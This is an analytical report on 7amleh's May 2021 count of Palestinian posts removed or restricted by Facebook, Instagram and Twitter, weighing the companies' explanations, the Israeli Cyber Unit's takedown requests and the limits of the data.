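# 7amleh's record of Palestinian posts removed by Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in May 2021

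## Sheikh Jarrah, 7amleh and the moderation rules in force in May 2021

In May 2021, users of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter reported that the platforms had removed hundreds of posts about Palestine, hidden hashtags and locked accounts. The posts dealt with the threatened eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighborhood of East Jerusalem, with police action at al-Aqsa Mosque, and then with the war in Gaza. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, collected such reports and published a count of them that month. Facebook and Instagram belong to Meta, which was called Facebook, Inc. until 28 October 2021. Meta said some of the removals were errors, while 7amleh saw a pattern of censorship. Judging between these accounts depends partly on how Meta found posts, which rules it applied to them, and what the Israeli government had asked it to take down, none of which users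 could see.

### From the eviction case to the ceasefire

The dispute in Sheikh Jarrah predates the founding of Israel. Nahalat Shimon, a pro-settler organization, relies on a 1970 law to argue that Jewish families owned the land before 1948, according to KEYT's *Israeli Supreme Court delays hearing on Palestinian evictions from East Jerusalem neighborhood*. In February 2021 a District Court authorized the eviction of four families, who sought to appeal to the Supreme Court. Protests were taking place by mid-April.

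7amleh's report on the removals says the Supreme Court announced the families' displacement on 6 May, which appears to be wrong. The court postponed its ruling that day, after the families told it that they had reached no compromise with the settlers, and set another hearing for 10 May. The Palestinian news agency WAFA (2021) reported this on the day, and Middle East Eye's *Sheikh Jarrah* gives the same account. On 9 May, after the Attorney General asked for time to consider whether to intervene, the court deferred the matter for at least 30 days and extended the stay on the evictions, as Ir Amim's *Supreme Court Postpones Hearing On The Pending Evictions* (2021) records. So throughout May the families were living under a lower court's eviction order that the Supreme Court had suspended. In August the judges still had not decided. Palestinians said the court had offered to let them stay as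 "protected tenants" if they recognized Israeli ownership, according to SBS's *Israeli court offers deal to Palestinians facing eviction from Jerusalem homes* (2021). The apparent error in 7amleh's report does not affect its count of removed posts.

The violence grew quickly in the days around those hearings. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that Meta later commissioned to review its conduct, reports that two Palestinians died on 6 May, Israeli police entered al-Aqsa Mosque during prayers on 7 May, and protesters and police clashed on 8 May. Israeli forces used tear gas, stun grenades and rubber-coated steel bullets at the mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, some of them inside the building. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that 1,000 Palestinians and at least 32 Israeli officers were injured between 7 and 10 May.

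On 10 May fighting began between Israel and Palestinian armed groups in Gaza. The two sides agreed on a ceasefire on 20 May, and the fighting stopped early the next day. Counts published during the war were provisional. *Implementation of Human Rights Council resolutions S-9/1 and S-12/1* (2022), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), gives later figures of 261 Palestinians killed, 67 of them children and at least 130 of them civilians, and 10 Israeli citizens and residents killed. OHCHR attributes at least 241 of the Palestinian deaths to Israeli attacks and says that Palestinian rockets falling short may have killed at least 18 more people. *Protection of Civilians Report* (2021), by the UN humanitarian office (OCHA), gives 13 deaths in Israel. OHCHR leaves out indirect deaths, which probably explains the gap. OCHA also counts 26 Palestinians killed in the West Bank during the same days.

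### What 7amleh is

7amleh (pronounced "hamla", Arabic for "campaign") is the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media. Nadim Nashif, its executive director, and Mona Shtaya, who worked on its advocacy, spoke for it in public during and after the crisis. The group logs removals, helps users appeal them and lobbies the companies. It is also one of Meta's Trusted Partners, civil society groups that have a special channel for reporting problems to the company. When an ordinary appeal has not worked, 7amleh can use that channel to ask Meta's staff to review a removed post or locked account, though Meta still makes the decision.

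7amleh was already a critic of Meta before May 2021, which is relevant when reading its figures. On 10 May, the day the fighting began, it launched its annual report on Palestinian digital rights (7amleh, 2021). *Hashtag Palestine 2020* (E.M., Carmel and colleagues, 2021) describes how 7amleh and others campaigned in 2020, under the hashtag #FacebookCensorsPalestine, against the appointment of Emi Palmor to the Oversight Board, the body Meta created to rule on appeals over removed content. Palmor is a former head of Israel's Justice Ministry. More than 25,000 people signed the campaign's petition. The report had little evidence on removals in 2020. It relied on some individual stories and a survey sent to 20 people in rights groups, media and student organizations, about 63 percent of whom said that platforms had censored their organization. The case-by-case collection of May 2021 was much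 more systematic.

### How a post came down

A removal on Facebook or Instagram could start with a report from another user or with Meta's software, including classifiers, which sort posts by how likely they are to break a rule. The flagged post could then go to a human reviewer, on Meta's staff or at an outside contractor, or an automated system could act on it with no person involved.

Nashif put much of the blame on user reports. In TIME's *Inside Facebook’s Meeting With Palestinian Officials Over Posts Inaccurately Flagged as Incitement* (2021), he described a smartphone app, promoted by the Israeli government, that notified volunteers of posts to report. He said that most of the volunteers could not read the Arabic and that the platforms often removed posts because of the volume of complaints. That may have happened in individual cases, but user reports do not appear to have been the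 usual route to removal under Meta's rules on terrorism. Human Rights Watch notes that from April to June 2021, Meta's automated tools found 99.7 percent of the content it identified under its dangerous organizations policy before any person flagged it. For hate speech, the shares were 97.6 percent on Facebook and 95.1 percent on Instagram. These percentages are company-wide, with no separate figure for Palestinian posts, and they do not measure how often the software was right.

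Much of Meta's moderation in this conflict was based on its dangerous organizations policy, which bars groups and people it designates as dangerous from having accounts and bars other users from praising, supporting or representing them. Meta draws many of the names from US terrorism lists, which include Hamas and the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine. Both are major Palestinian political movements with armed wings, so a user could break the rule by expressing support for one of them without endorsing violence. The reliance on US lists also led to the hiding of the al-Aqsa hashtag. Whether Meta had to do this is disputed. BSR writes that the policy incorporates legal obligations concerning designated terrorist organizations. Human Rights Watch answers that, as far as outsiders can tell, US law does not forbid listed groups to use a free platform and does not treat hosting them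 as "material support". Users could not easily tell what the policy prohibited, because Meta kept its list of designated groups secret and published new details of how it defined praise, support and representation only on 24 June, a month after the ceasefire.

Moderation also differed by language, whatever the people who wrote the rules intended. Meta had a classifier to detect hostile speech in Arabic posts but none for Hebrew ones.

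A removal usually put a strike on the account, and strikes brought penalties that varied by rule. According to BSR, Meta treated a breach of its dangerous organizations policy as more severe than incitement to violence or hate speech. More severe breaches led to longer restrictions or extra ones, such as a ban on creating ads. For less severe breaches, Meta might make an account harder to find, so that people had to type its exact name, or place its posts lower in other users' feeds. Meta told users when it had made their account harder to find, but not when it had lowered their posts. Counts that rely on users' own reports may therefore miss lowered posts, because users could only guess at the penalty from falling views. If a user appealed and won, Meta lifted both the strike and the penalty, but a user who never appealed kept both, even if the removal had been a mistake.

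Meta also applied stricter rules in certain places. On 23 April it made Jerusalem a "temporary high-risk location", and on 13 May it extended that status to all of Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. In these locations Meta restricts calls to bring weapons to places with signs of coming violence, such as the site of a protest. It also more strictly enforces its rule on veiled threats, which covers coded statements that leave the method of harm unclear. BSR notes that reviewers need a lot of context to apply this rule. The status covers everyone in the area, including Israelis, but stricter enforcement of the veiled threats rule is likely to produce more errors where reviewers know the dialect and the politics less well.

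Meta also reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared content in Israel and Palestine during the crisis, whatever its subject. Users knew little about this at the time. As late as October 2021, the only special measure Human Rights Watch could find that Meta had publicly acknowledged was a "special operations center" to monitor content.

### The Cyber Unit's requests

Governments can also ask for removals. Israel does so through the Cyber Unit, an office the State Attorney set up in September 2015. The most detailed account of its work is in the Supreme Court of Israel's ruling in *Adalah Legal Center for Arab Minority Rights in Israel v. State Attorney's Office* (2021). The unit can seek a court order under a 2017 law against certain kinds of content, including gambling, child abuse material and the online activity of terrorist organizations. That law does not cover incitement to violence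 or racism, and bills to widen it failed. For incitement, the unit instead uses what it calls voluntary enforcement, which involves no judge.

A voluntary request usually begins when a security agency sends the unit a post. An examiner checks whether the post looks like an offense under Israeli law, and a lawyer in the unit checks again. The unit may forward the post only if it also violates the platform's terms of use, if factors such as its severity or likely spread justify a report, and if the case for removal outweighs freedom of expression. The platform then decides under its own rules. Several platforms have given the unit "reliable reporter" status, so they review its reports before others. 7amleh's Trusted Partner channel is the civil society counterpart, though 7amleh mostly uses it to get content restored. About 99 percent of the unit's reports in 2018 concerned terrorism or incitement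 to violence, and 87 percent of them went to Facebook.

The court reproduces the unit's own figures:

| Year | Items reported | Share removed, in whole or in part |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,241 | 76.5% |
| 2017 | 12,351 | 88% |
| 2018 | 14,283 | about 92% |
| 2019 | 19,606 | about 90% |

The number of posts may be much larger, because a single report can contain dozens or hundreds of links. Human Rights Watch cites a 2018 report by the State Attorney's Office for a 90 percent compliance rate across all platforms, which is close to the court's figures. It adds that it knows of no occasion on which Meta disputed that figure.

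A rate of 90 percent may mean that the platforms defer to a government that can make trouble for them. It may also mean that the unit picks posts that plainly break the rules, as its procedure requires, and that a report from anyone else would have had the same result. Researchers would need the posts to tell which explanation is right, and neither the unit nor the platforms have published them.

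7amleh's own figure for Facebook, 81 percent in 2020, is less reliable. E.M. and colleagues write that Facebook received 913 requests from Israel to delete or block pages between January and June 2020 and accepted 81 percent of them, citing Facebook's transparency report. TIME repeated the figure as the share of the Cyber Unit's requests that Facebook approved in 2020, although it covers only half the year. A larger problem is that, according to Human Rights Watch, Meta publishes figures on legal orders but none on requests based on its own community standards, which are the kind the Cyber Unit makes. The total of 913 is also too small, since 87 percent of the unit's reports in 2018, more than 12,000, went to Facebook. The passage in 7amleh's report also discusses government requests for user data, and the 913 may well be those. Until someone traces the number to its origin, it is safer not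 to use it as a measure of takedowns.

Two Israeli rights groups, Adalah and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, had asked the Supreme Court to stop the voluntary requests. The court refused on 12 April 2021, less than a month before the police entered al-Aqsa. The state had argued that it was merely passing on information, as any user might. Justice Hanan Melcer rejected that argument and held that a request from the unit is a governmental act and needs legal authority. But he found enough authority in the government's residual powers, as long as nobody had shown that the requests "directly and certainly" led to a violation of basic rights or that the platforms were not really deciding for themselves. The petitioners had no such proof, and they had not made the platforms parties to the case. Proof would have been hard to get because the unit had failed to document the content it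 wanted removed, which Melcer criticized. In Adalah's *Israeli Supreme Court green lights Israel's 'Cyber Unit'*, the group's lawyer said that the court had given the state a "blank check". The legal scholars Shadmy and Shany (2021) called the decision significant yet deeply flawed.

### Gantz's meeting with Meta

In the first ten days of the fighting, the Cyber Unit sent more than 1,500 requests, by its own account a 700 percent increase. On 13 May Benny Gantz, then both defense minister and justice minister, spoke to company executives by video call. According to The New Arab's *Facebook to meet with Palestinian officials over online 'hate speech'*, the call included Nick Clegg and Joel Kaplan, two of Meta's most senior policy executives; Jordana Cutler, its policy director for Israel; and several TikTok executives. In a statement quoted by TIME, Gantz's office said he had asked the executives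 to commit to removing incitement to violence and disinformation and to respond quickly to the Cyber Unit, and had spoken of "extremist elements that are seeking to do damage to our country". Meta's executives met the Palestinian prime minister five days after the call.

It is hard to say what the meeting changed. A Justice Ministry official told TIME a week later that Meta had become somewhat faster, and that the ministry wanted more. The approval rates for the war were well below those of earlier years. Auslender (2021), in *Who gets to define incitement?*, reports that Facebook had approved 61 percent of 502 requests and Instagram 45 percent of 190, compared with 81 percent of 185 at Twitter and 91 percent of 350 at TikTok. The State Attorney's Office replied that outright refusals were negligible and that about 30 percent of its requests were still unanswered, so the final rates may have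 been higher. Meta widened its high-risk status on the same day as the call, but BSR's timeline does not connect the two, and the escalation on the ground is enough to explain the change.

The Cyber Unit's requests might also have affected posts they didn't name. Platforms train classifiers on content they have already removed, so posts taken down at the unit's request could have led the software to flag similar ones. TIME asked Meta whether it used those posts for training, and a spokesperson declined to answer.

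## How the companies explained the removals

Meta was more willing to discuss its own mistakes than the Cyber Unit's requests. In May 2021 it attributed missing content to a software bug, a hashtag restricted in error and a ranking rule that had a larger effect than it expected. Twitter blamed a spam filter. Later evidence mostly supports Meta's accounts of particular incidents, but they explain only some of the removals, and Meta did not mention one deliberate measure it had taken.

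### The vanished Instagram stories

On the night of 5 May, users began to find their Instagram stories about Sheikh Jarrah missing. Stories are posts that disappear after 24 hours unless the user saves them, but saved ones were missing too. On 6 May, Instagram tweeted that this was a "widespread global technical issue not related to any particular topic", CTV News reported. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, then apologized. In a statement quoted in The New Arab's *Instagram says 'technical issue' caused removal of Sheikh Jarrah posts*, he said the bug had affected millions of people's stories, had nothing to do with their content and was now fixed.

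Instagram gave the technical details soon afterwards, in a statement that Estus reprinted in Indian Country Today. When someone deletes or archives a post, Instagram also deletes any story in which another user has reshared it. Just after midnight on 6 May, Instagram's systems automatically launched an update to improve how they check for missing posts. The update wrongly treated reshared media posted before midnight as missing, so the stories containing it disappeared. The fault lasted until about 3 a.m. Pacific time and affected the United States and Brazil most. Instagram said it had restored everything.

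This account is credible because people spread campaigns by resharing each other's posts, so a fault in resharing would affect political material heavily even if the software did not select posts by subject. Campaigners with no link to Palestine lost stories at the same time. 5 May was a day of awareness for missing and murdered Indigenous women in North America, and by the following afternoon one Indigenous women's group had collected 92 reports of missing posts. A fault limited to reshared material would explain why not all stories vanished, which creators raised as an objection, according to Lim and Alrasheed's *Beyond a technical bug*. BSR also accepted that there had been a worldwide glitch. It is still unclear why Colombian posts had disappeared before 6 May. PressProgress' *Instagram Apologizes For Deleting Posts About Missing and Murdered Indigenous Women* (2021) reports those losses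 and says that Meta did not respond when asked about them.

The bug does not explain suspended accounts. Instagram removed the account of Muna El-Kurd, who had been posting videos of Israeli forces using violence against Palestinians. A spokesperson told The New Arab that the company had removed it in error and restored it, but did not say what the error was. The bug also does not explain removals for which users were given a reason. The Intercept (2021) reported that many users were told their posts broke the rules on "hate speech or symbols". Human Rights Watch documented three such removals. One post was a screenshot of *New York Times* opinion headlines, with a comment urging Palestinians never to concede their rights, and another was a political cartoon. The third was a photograph of the user's family's apartment building before Israeli missiles struck it on 15 May, more than a week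 after Instagram had fixed the bug. Instagram restored all three after complaints.

In Al Jazeera's *Palestinians criticise social media censorship over Sheikh Jarrah* (2021), Mona Shtaya of 7amleh rejected Mosseri's statement. She called the companies' excuses "neither logical nor convincing" and said that 7amleh was still receiving reports about Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. She was probably wrong to dismiss the bug, but right that it could not account for everything. *Instagram, Twitter blame glitches for deleting Palestinian posts* (Gebeily, 2021) reports that some posts by Hind Khoudary, a Palestinian journalist in Turkey, came back on 7 May. Others were still missing, including one from 8 May, after the announced fix. By 10 May, 7amleh had received more than 200 complaints.

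### The al-Aqsa hashtags

On 7 May, the day Israeli police entered al-Aqsa Mosque, Instagram hid hashtags with the mosque's name. Users were posting videos of the violence under #AlAqsa and two Arabic spellings of it. A Meta spokesperson told The National that the Arabic hashtags "were restricted in error" and that this was unrelated to the stories bug, but did not say what had gone wrong.

Meta's employees were already complaining. Over the following weekend, according to BuzzFeed News, one wrote in an internal group that outsiders saw the company as silencing political speech and apologizing later. The employee asked why nobody consulted the company's Middle East specialists before removing sensitive hashtags. Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of enforcing the platforms' rules, replied that teams were "triaging and unblocking any issues as they come up".

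On 11 May an employee reported that Instagram had removed an infographic about events at the mosque. After filing an internal grievance, the employee learned that the reason was "a reference to 'alaqsa' which is a designated organization". Instagram restored the image. The employee compared the removal to taking down every post that mentioned Washington because a banned group called itself "Washington's troublemakers".

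The next day, a member of the team responsible for the dangerous organizations policy explained the error in an internal post. The team member wrote that Al-Aqsa "is also the name of an organization sanctioned by the United States ...". This apparently referred to the al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed Palestinian coalition in the West Bank. The team member added that the policy did not call for removing things that merely shared a name with a designated group, so any removal based only on the mosque's name was a mistake.

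Ashraf Zeitoon, Meta's head of policy for the Middle East and North Africa from 2014 to 2017, told BuzzFeed News that the explanation was "a lame excuse". He said Meta employed some of the world's top terrorism experts, who could surely tell the Al-Aqsa mosque from the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades. He suggested that the real causes might be a fear of upsetting Israeli interests and a flood of user reports.

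BSR gave a more specific explanation in September 2022. A worker at an outside contractor had been adding terms to a block list, which a platform uses to automatically hide words or hashtags from search. The worker entered #AlAqsa while drawing on an updated US Treasury list that included the al-Aqsa brigade. BSR presented this as an example of poor oversight. The explanation also answers much of Zeitoon's objection, because contractors could add terms without approval from Meta's own staff, whose experts might well have caught the mistake. Meta (2022) said that contractors now needed its internal experts to approve new terms.

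TIME, citing the internal posts obtained by BuzzFeed News, wrote that an AI system had mistaken posts about the mosque for references to a banned group, and CJR's *Social networks accused of censoring Palestinian content* (2021) also blamed moderation algorithms. But the passages BuzzFeed News quoted from those internal posts do not mention AI, and a Meta spokesperson told the outlet that the cause was human error. BSR's finding about the hashtag supports the spokesperson's account. A person made the wrong entry, and the software automatically applied it to every search, whatever the posts were about, so the error did not require a classifier to misread them.

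Meta also denied that any government had asked for the hashtag restriction, and BSR's account explains the restriction without such a request. Instagram told The National that it had not removed any content at a government's request. It said this in the first days of the crisis, so the statement cannot cover the requests that the Cyber Unit later said Instagram had approved during the war. Later in May, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said that Meta might restrict a post locally if it broke a country's law, and that it had no special process for Israel. He did not address the Cyber Unit's voluntary requests, and outsiders still cannot check how many of those Meta granted. In its final update on the BSR review in December 2025, Meta (2025) said it was still developing the systems to count such removals.

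### Deleted posts and the employees' appeals

Meta also deleted posts about al-Aqsa. According to an internal post that BuzzFeed News described on 27 May, automated systems and moderators had deleted some 470 posts mentioning al-Aqsa over at least five days, citing terrorism and hate speech. The contractor's entry cannot by itself explain these deletions, because a block list hides a hashtag from search but leaves the posts in place. The infographic suggests that reviewers or other software were also treating the mosque's name as a reference to a banned group, but BSR did not say how that happened. Some of the 470 posts may also have broken the rules for other reasons.

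Meta's leadership was slow to acknowledge this, even internally. On 21 May James Mitchell, a vice president who oversaw content moderation, told staff that the company had "not identified any ongoing systemic issues". He admitted one error, the enforcement against the phrase "Al Aqsa", and said that Meta had fixed it "immediately", but the deletions had gone on for five days. Mitchell also praised the precision of the classifiers that automatically removed hate speech and incitement.

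About 30 employees had evidence that those classifiers were making mistakes. They had formed a group to file internal appeals over posts they thought Meta had wrongly removed, and had filed more than 80 by the third week of May. They found that in a "large majority" of the cases where Meta reversed its decision, an automated system had produced a false positive, usually by misclassifying a post as hate speech. In other cases Meta had removed pictures of police and protesters as bullying or harassment. These results show that automation caused wrongful removals, although it was not the original cause of the hashtag block. They can't be used to estimate an error rate for Palestinian posts in general, because the employees chose which posts to appeal.

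User reports may have contributed to mistaken removals. An internal document of 17 May showed that users in Israel had filed nearly 155,000 reports under the terrorism rules in a week, more than users in any other country. One employee calculated that this was ten times the number from the Palestinian territories, although Israel had only a little more than twice as many Facebook users. The employee asked whether these reports had contributed to over-enforcement. Meta's software found most terrorism-related content before any user reported it, so user reports were probably not the main cause, but more reports mean that more posts are reviewed and more mistakes are possible.

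Zeitoon and three other former employees pointed to how Meta was organized. They told BuzzFeed News that the staff who dealt with governments also had a say in moderation, and that the company had a policy director for Israel but no equivalent for Palestinians. Stone replied that the policy team now had a member focused on Palestine and Jordan.

The dissent then spread well beyond the employees filing appeals. At least 174 employees anonymously signed an open letter calling for an outside audit of how Meta enforced its rules on Arab and Muslim content, according to the Financial Times' *Facebook employees demand changes around Palestinian content*. The letter also asked for an internal task force on bias in human and automated moderation. Arab News' *Facebook employees call for change in relation to Palestinian content* (2021) put the number of signatories at around 200. Lyons (2021), in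 *Instagram making changes to its algorithm*, noted that the employees behind the earlier appeals did not think the censorship was deliberate. One of them said moderation at scale is biased against any marginalized group.

### Twitter's suspended accounts

Twitter users mostly complained about losing their accounts. Sada Social, another Palestinian digital rights group, identified at least 50 suspended accounts that had shared information about Sheikh Jarrah. Twitter told The National that an automated spam filter had acted on "a number of accounts" in error and that the company was restoring them. This explanation is plausible because many accounts posting the same hashtag and links within a few hours can look like spam. Sada Social alleged that Twitter had colluded with the Israeli security services, but the statement Al Jazeera quoted contains no evidence.

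The spam filter does not explain the best-known case, that of the Palestinian-American writer Mariam Barghouti. She was tweeting from a protest near Ramallah on 11 May when Twitter restricted her account. Twitter replaced her profile text and several recent tweets with a notice that the account violated its media policy, which covers gory, violent and adult images. It also asked her to delete some tweets. In Vice's *Twitter Said It Restricted Palestinian Writer's Account by Accident*, she said she did not know which ones, because Israeli military jeeps were chasing her and other protesters at the time.

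Twitter lifted the restriction after about an hour and told Barghouti there had been "no violation", according to Techdirt's *Twitter Briefly Restricts Account Of Writer Reporting From The West Bank*. Twitter repeatedly refused to tell Vice which rule it thought she had broken, and Vice found nothing in her recent tweets that appeared to violate the media policy. Twitter did not say whether a person or a machine had made the mistake. Barghouti thought her case had received attention only because she was well known, and other writers had publicized it within the hour. BSR reviewed only Meta, so there is no comparable outside check on Twitter's explanations.

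### The meeting with Mohammad Shtayyeh

On 18 May, five days after the call with Gantz, Meta's executives held a video meeting with Mohammad Shtayyeh, the Palestinian prime minister. Nick Clegg led Meta's team, which included Joel Kaplan and Azzam Alameddin, the policy chief for the Middle East and North Africa. Husam Zomlot, head of the Palestinian mission to the UK, gave TIME an account of what the executives said.

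Zomlot said the executives apologized and acknowledged that Meta had wrongly labeled words Palestinians commonly use, including "martyr" and "resistance", as incitement to violence. He said they promised to "revisit and reevaluate their framework". The Palestinian officials believed Meta had admitted to an "inherent issue with their algorithms".

When TIME asked, a Meta spokesperson did not deny that Clegg's team had apologized for the al-Aqsa episode or promised to re-evaluate how Meta dealt with similar posts and language. This does not confirm Zomlot's account, and TIME reports no response to the claim about algorithms. Admitting a general fault in the software would also have conflicted with Mitchell's message to staff three days later. The executives may have conceded mistakes with particular words, and the Palestinian side may have understood this as a broader admission.

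The complaint about "martyr" was serious. Palestinians use the Arabic word, *shaheed*, for anyone killed by Israeli forces, including civilians. According to The National, Meta treated it as falling under the dangerous organizations policy, so a post mourning a relative could resemble praise for a terrorist. QUT's *Social media platforms are complicit in censoring Palestinian voices* reported that Meta said in a letter to the Palestinian mission that it would work to resolve the moderation problems and look into alleged campaigns to incite violence against Palestinians in Israel.

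### Reduced reach

Many users said their posts were still up but far fewer people were seeing them. On 12 May Mohammed El-Kurd, an activist who lives in Sheikh Jarrah, tweeted that views of his Instagram stories had fallen from 150,000 to about 50,000. Employees looked into it, according to internal documents described in *Facebook employees questioned apparent restrictions on Palestinian activist's account* (Looft, 2021). One wrote that Instagram appeared to be demoting his stories by mistake, that it had wrongly acted against his content before, and that Meta had meanwhile decided to reduce over-enforcement against posts from Palestine. Another found no restrictions imposed by the team that deals with fake accounts. A week after the first report, staff were still asking what had gone wrong, and the documents do not show whether anyone found out.

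Instagram also put warning labels on some of El-Kurd's stories, so that users had to click through to see them. Human Rights Watch found one label, from 24 May, on a picture of an Israeli police truck. The original post, on another user's account, had no label. Meta replied in a letter in July that a label could cover a whole set of images even if only one needed one. Human Rights Watch could not see the other images in the set, so it could not check whether that had happened here.

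At the end of May Instagram gave a general explanation for low views. It said its ranking system had favored original stories over reshared posts because the company believed people were more interested in original stories from close friends. It would now gradually give the two equal weight. A spokeswoman quoted in BBC's *Gaza conflict* said that the rule applied to reshared posts on any subject and that Instagram was not suppressing particular views. She added that the company had seen the problem over a long period and was not reacting only to the recent controversy. The rule would have reduced the reach of many pro-Palestinian posts, which users were resharing widely. It does less to explain a fall in views of videos that El-Kurd filmed and posted himself, since those counted as original.

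The explanation was also incomplete, because it left out Meta's temporary reduction of repeatedly reshared content in Israel and Palestine. This "break-the-glass" measure was meant to lower the risk of online posts leading to violence, and was separate from Instagram's standing preference for original stories. Human Rights Watch asked Meta about temporary measures in June 2021, but Meta replied without answering its specific questions. The public learned of the measure only from BSR's review in September 2022. The measure probably hurt Palestinian campaigners more than most users, because they relied on resharing to reach people abroad.

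BSR named two other possible causes of reduced reach: the brief Instagram glitches of 5–6 May and the penalties that came with strikes, which could last much longer. BSR called strikes from wrongful removals a key problem of that month. A user who lost a post for mentioning al-Aqsa could also lose part of their audience at the height of the crisis. Neither BSR nor Meta has published figures on how much each cause contributed.

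## What 7amleh counted between 6 and 19 May

7amleh published its count, *The Attacks on Palestinian Digital Rights*, on 21 May, the day the fighting stopped. It had collected about 500 cases in two weeks. Each case was one report of a removal or restriction, though 7amleh called them "digital rights violations". The count shows much more of what happened that month than the companies' explanations of single faults, but some of its figures don't add up, and 7amleh concluded more from it than the method supports.

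### How 7amleh collected the cases

People reported cases through a Google Form in six languages, according to a 7amleh text reposted in Palestina Komitee's *7amleh issued a new report entitled ‘The attacks on Palestinian digital rights’* (2022). 7amleh shared the form on its own social media channels and through partners. The Independent names four of them, all American groups: MPower Change, Adalah Justice, Jewish Voice for Peace and Eyewitness Palestine. Some of the reports therefore probably came from supporters abroad, and 7amleh's figures do not separate those from reports by Palestinians. Al Jazeera reported that Mona Shtaya also appealed on Twitter on 7 May for usernames, links and screenshots.

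7amleh then passed the cases to the companies and recorded their replies. In a press release, 7amleh (2021) said that 3 percent of the reports lacked the information needed to do this. The French edition, 7amleh's *Rapport sur les Incidents Relatifs aux Droits Numériques* (2021), details the outcomes. It dates the cases from 6 to 18 May, while the press release gives 19 May as the end date.

Half the cases (250) concerned Instagram, 179 Facebook, 55 Twitter and 4 TikTok, although 7amleh said it had heard of many more on TikTok. The table combines the French edition's figures for the three main platforms.

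| | Instagram | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 250 | 179 | 55 |
| User given no reason | 66% | 47% | 96% |
| Restored | 12 | 9 | about 49 |
| Company upheld its decision | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Still under review or awaiting restoration | 26 | 42 | 5 |
| Automatic reply only | 142 | 57 | none listed |
| Temporary restriction, listed separately | none listed | 64 | none listed |
| Outcome not given | 69 | 0 | 0 |

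### Instagram

Deleted stories were the largest group on Instagram. 7amleh counted 134 and gave their share as 45 percent, but 134 is 54 percent of the 250 Instagram cases. The most likely explanation is that one case could include several restrictions, such as a deleted story followed by a locked account. If 134 stories were 45 percent of the total, there were about 298 restrictions. The other shares would then come to roughly 42 restricted accounts, 36 closed accounts, 33 removed posts and 12 complaints of fewer story views. The remaining 14 percent included warnings, deleted comments, limits on ads and an app that would not open, which may have had nothing to do with moderation.

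In 46 percent of the Instagram cases the user received no notice, and in another 20 percent Instagram gave no specific reason. The stories bug probably accounts for many of these cases, rather than secretive moderation, because when software wrongly treats a post as missing, there is no rule to cite and no reason to send a notice. The bug is a less likely explanation when Instagram gave a reason. It cited hate speech in 11 percent of all Instagram cases, or roughly 30, and its community guidelines in 10 percent. In the rest, users received messages on subjects ranging from dangerous organizations to proof of identity.

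The outcomes 7amleh lists for Instagram add up to 181, which leaves 69 cases unexplained. Some of these may be stories that came back when Instagram fixed the bug. 7amleh noted that some story content had returned automatically and that Instagram had confirmed only 12 restorations to it, so the true number of restorations was probably higher. 7amleh also told Instagram that posts under the al-Aqsa hashtag had disappeared, and Instagram responded by lifting the restriction.

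### Facebook and Twitter

Facebook users mostly reported action against their accounts, with restrictions making up 37 percent of the cases and suspensions 23 percent. Removed content made up another 31 percent. The other 9 percent included hidden hashtags and attempted hacking, which is not a moderation action by Facebook. Facebook cited its community standards in 27 percent of cases and hate speech in 10 percent.

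The Facebook outcomes add up to 179, but few were decisions. In 57 cases, 7amleh had received only an automatic message saying the pandemic was slowing reviews. It listed 64 others as temporary restrictions, without saying whether Facebook considered them justified. Facebook had restored content or access in 9 cases and stood by its decision in 7.

Twitter was much more responsive, acting favorably on 89 percent of its 55 cases. It upheld its decision in one case and had yet to restore five. About 50 of the cases were account suspensions, nearly all without a stated reason. The many quick reversals are consistent with Twitter's explanation that a spam filter had suspended accounts by mistake. Separately from the 55 cases, 7amleh objected that Twitter was suggesting misspelled hashtags, such as #SaveSheikhJarrahh with an extra "h", which could split a campaign's audience. Autocomplete may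 have picked up the misspellings from users' typing errors.

The three platforms had decided 79 cases and reversed themselves in about 70, with Twitter accounting for most of the reversals. Instagram and Facebook had reversed themselves in 21 cases and upheld their decisions in 8, with hundreds still undecided. The early decisions may also be unrepresentative, since plain mistakes are the easiest to settle quickly.

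### Did the reports disprove the bug explanation?

7amleh's main argument against Instagram's explanation was that about 68 percent of the reports reached 7amleh after Instagram announced, on 7 May, that it had fixed the bug. The Association for Progressive Communications and 7amleh repeated this argument to the UN Human Rights Council in *Dramatic increase in digital rights violations of Palestinians in May 2021* (2021).

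This argument is weaker than it first appears because the 68 percent is based on when people filed reports, not when Instagram removed anything. Someone who lost a story on 6 May might not notice for days, or might not hear of the form until the following week. Shtaya appealed for reports on the day of Instagram's announcement, so 7amleh was still finding the people affected by the bug.

The count ran for 13 or 14 days, all but the first two of them after the 7 May announcement. If reports had arrived at a steady rate, about 85 percent would have come in after the announcement. Only 68 percent did, so reports were arriving faster at the start, with about a third of them in the first two days. The bug would have produced a burst of early cases like this, and 7amleh observed that deleted stories were more common in the first week.

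The kinds of restriction 7amleh recorded are better evidence against Instagram's explanation than the 68 percent figure is. The bug affected stories on Instagram, while 234 of the cases concerned Facebook and Twitter.

### What a self-selected sample can show

People chose whether to report, so the count is useful mainly for showing what kinds of thing happened. It shows that users reported suspensions, removals and lost reach on several platforms at once. The companies often gave no reason to the users who reported to 7amleh. The figures imply about 300 such cases out of 484 on the three main platforms, though the bug inflates that number. The reversals are the strongest part of the record because the company itself changed the outcome in those cases.

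The count can't show how often the platforms wrongly removed Palestinian posts. That would require the total number of posts about Palestine, the number removed and a check of whether each removal followed the rules. The 500 cases could be a small fraction of the mistakes, because people who had never heard of 7amleh didn't report to it. The cases could also include many correct removals, because anyone angry about a removal could file a report, whether or not the post broke a rule. 7amleh sorted the cases by type of restriction and by the reason given to the user, not by what the posts said, so readers can't judge whether the posts broke the rules.

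The count also does not establish that the platforms treated Palestinians worse than Israelis. 7amleh did not collect a matching sample of removed Hebrew posts, and Israelis would have had little reason to report their removed posts to a Palestinian group.

Those who repeated the number tended to omit these limits. 7amleh's press release referred to "more than 500 reports" of violations, but Mondoweiss' *Big tech censors Palestinian advocacy around the world* (2021) stated that as many as 500 violations "were committed".

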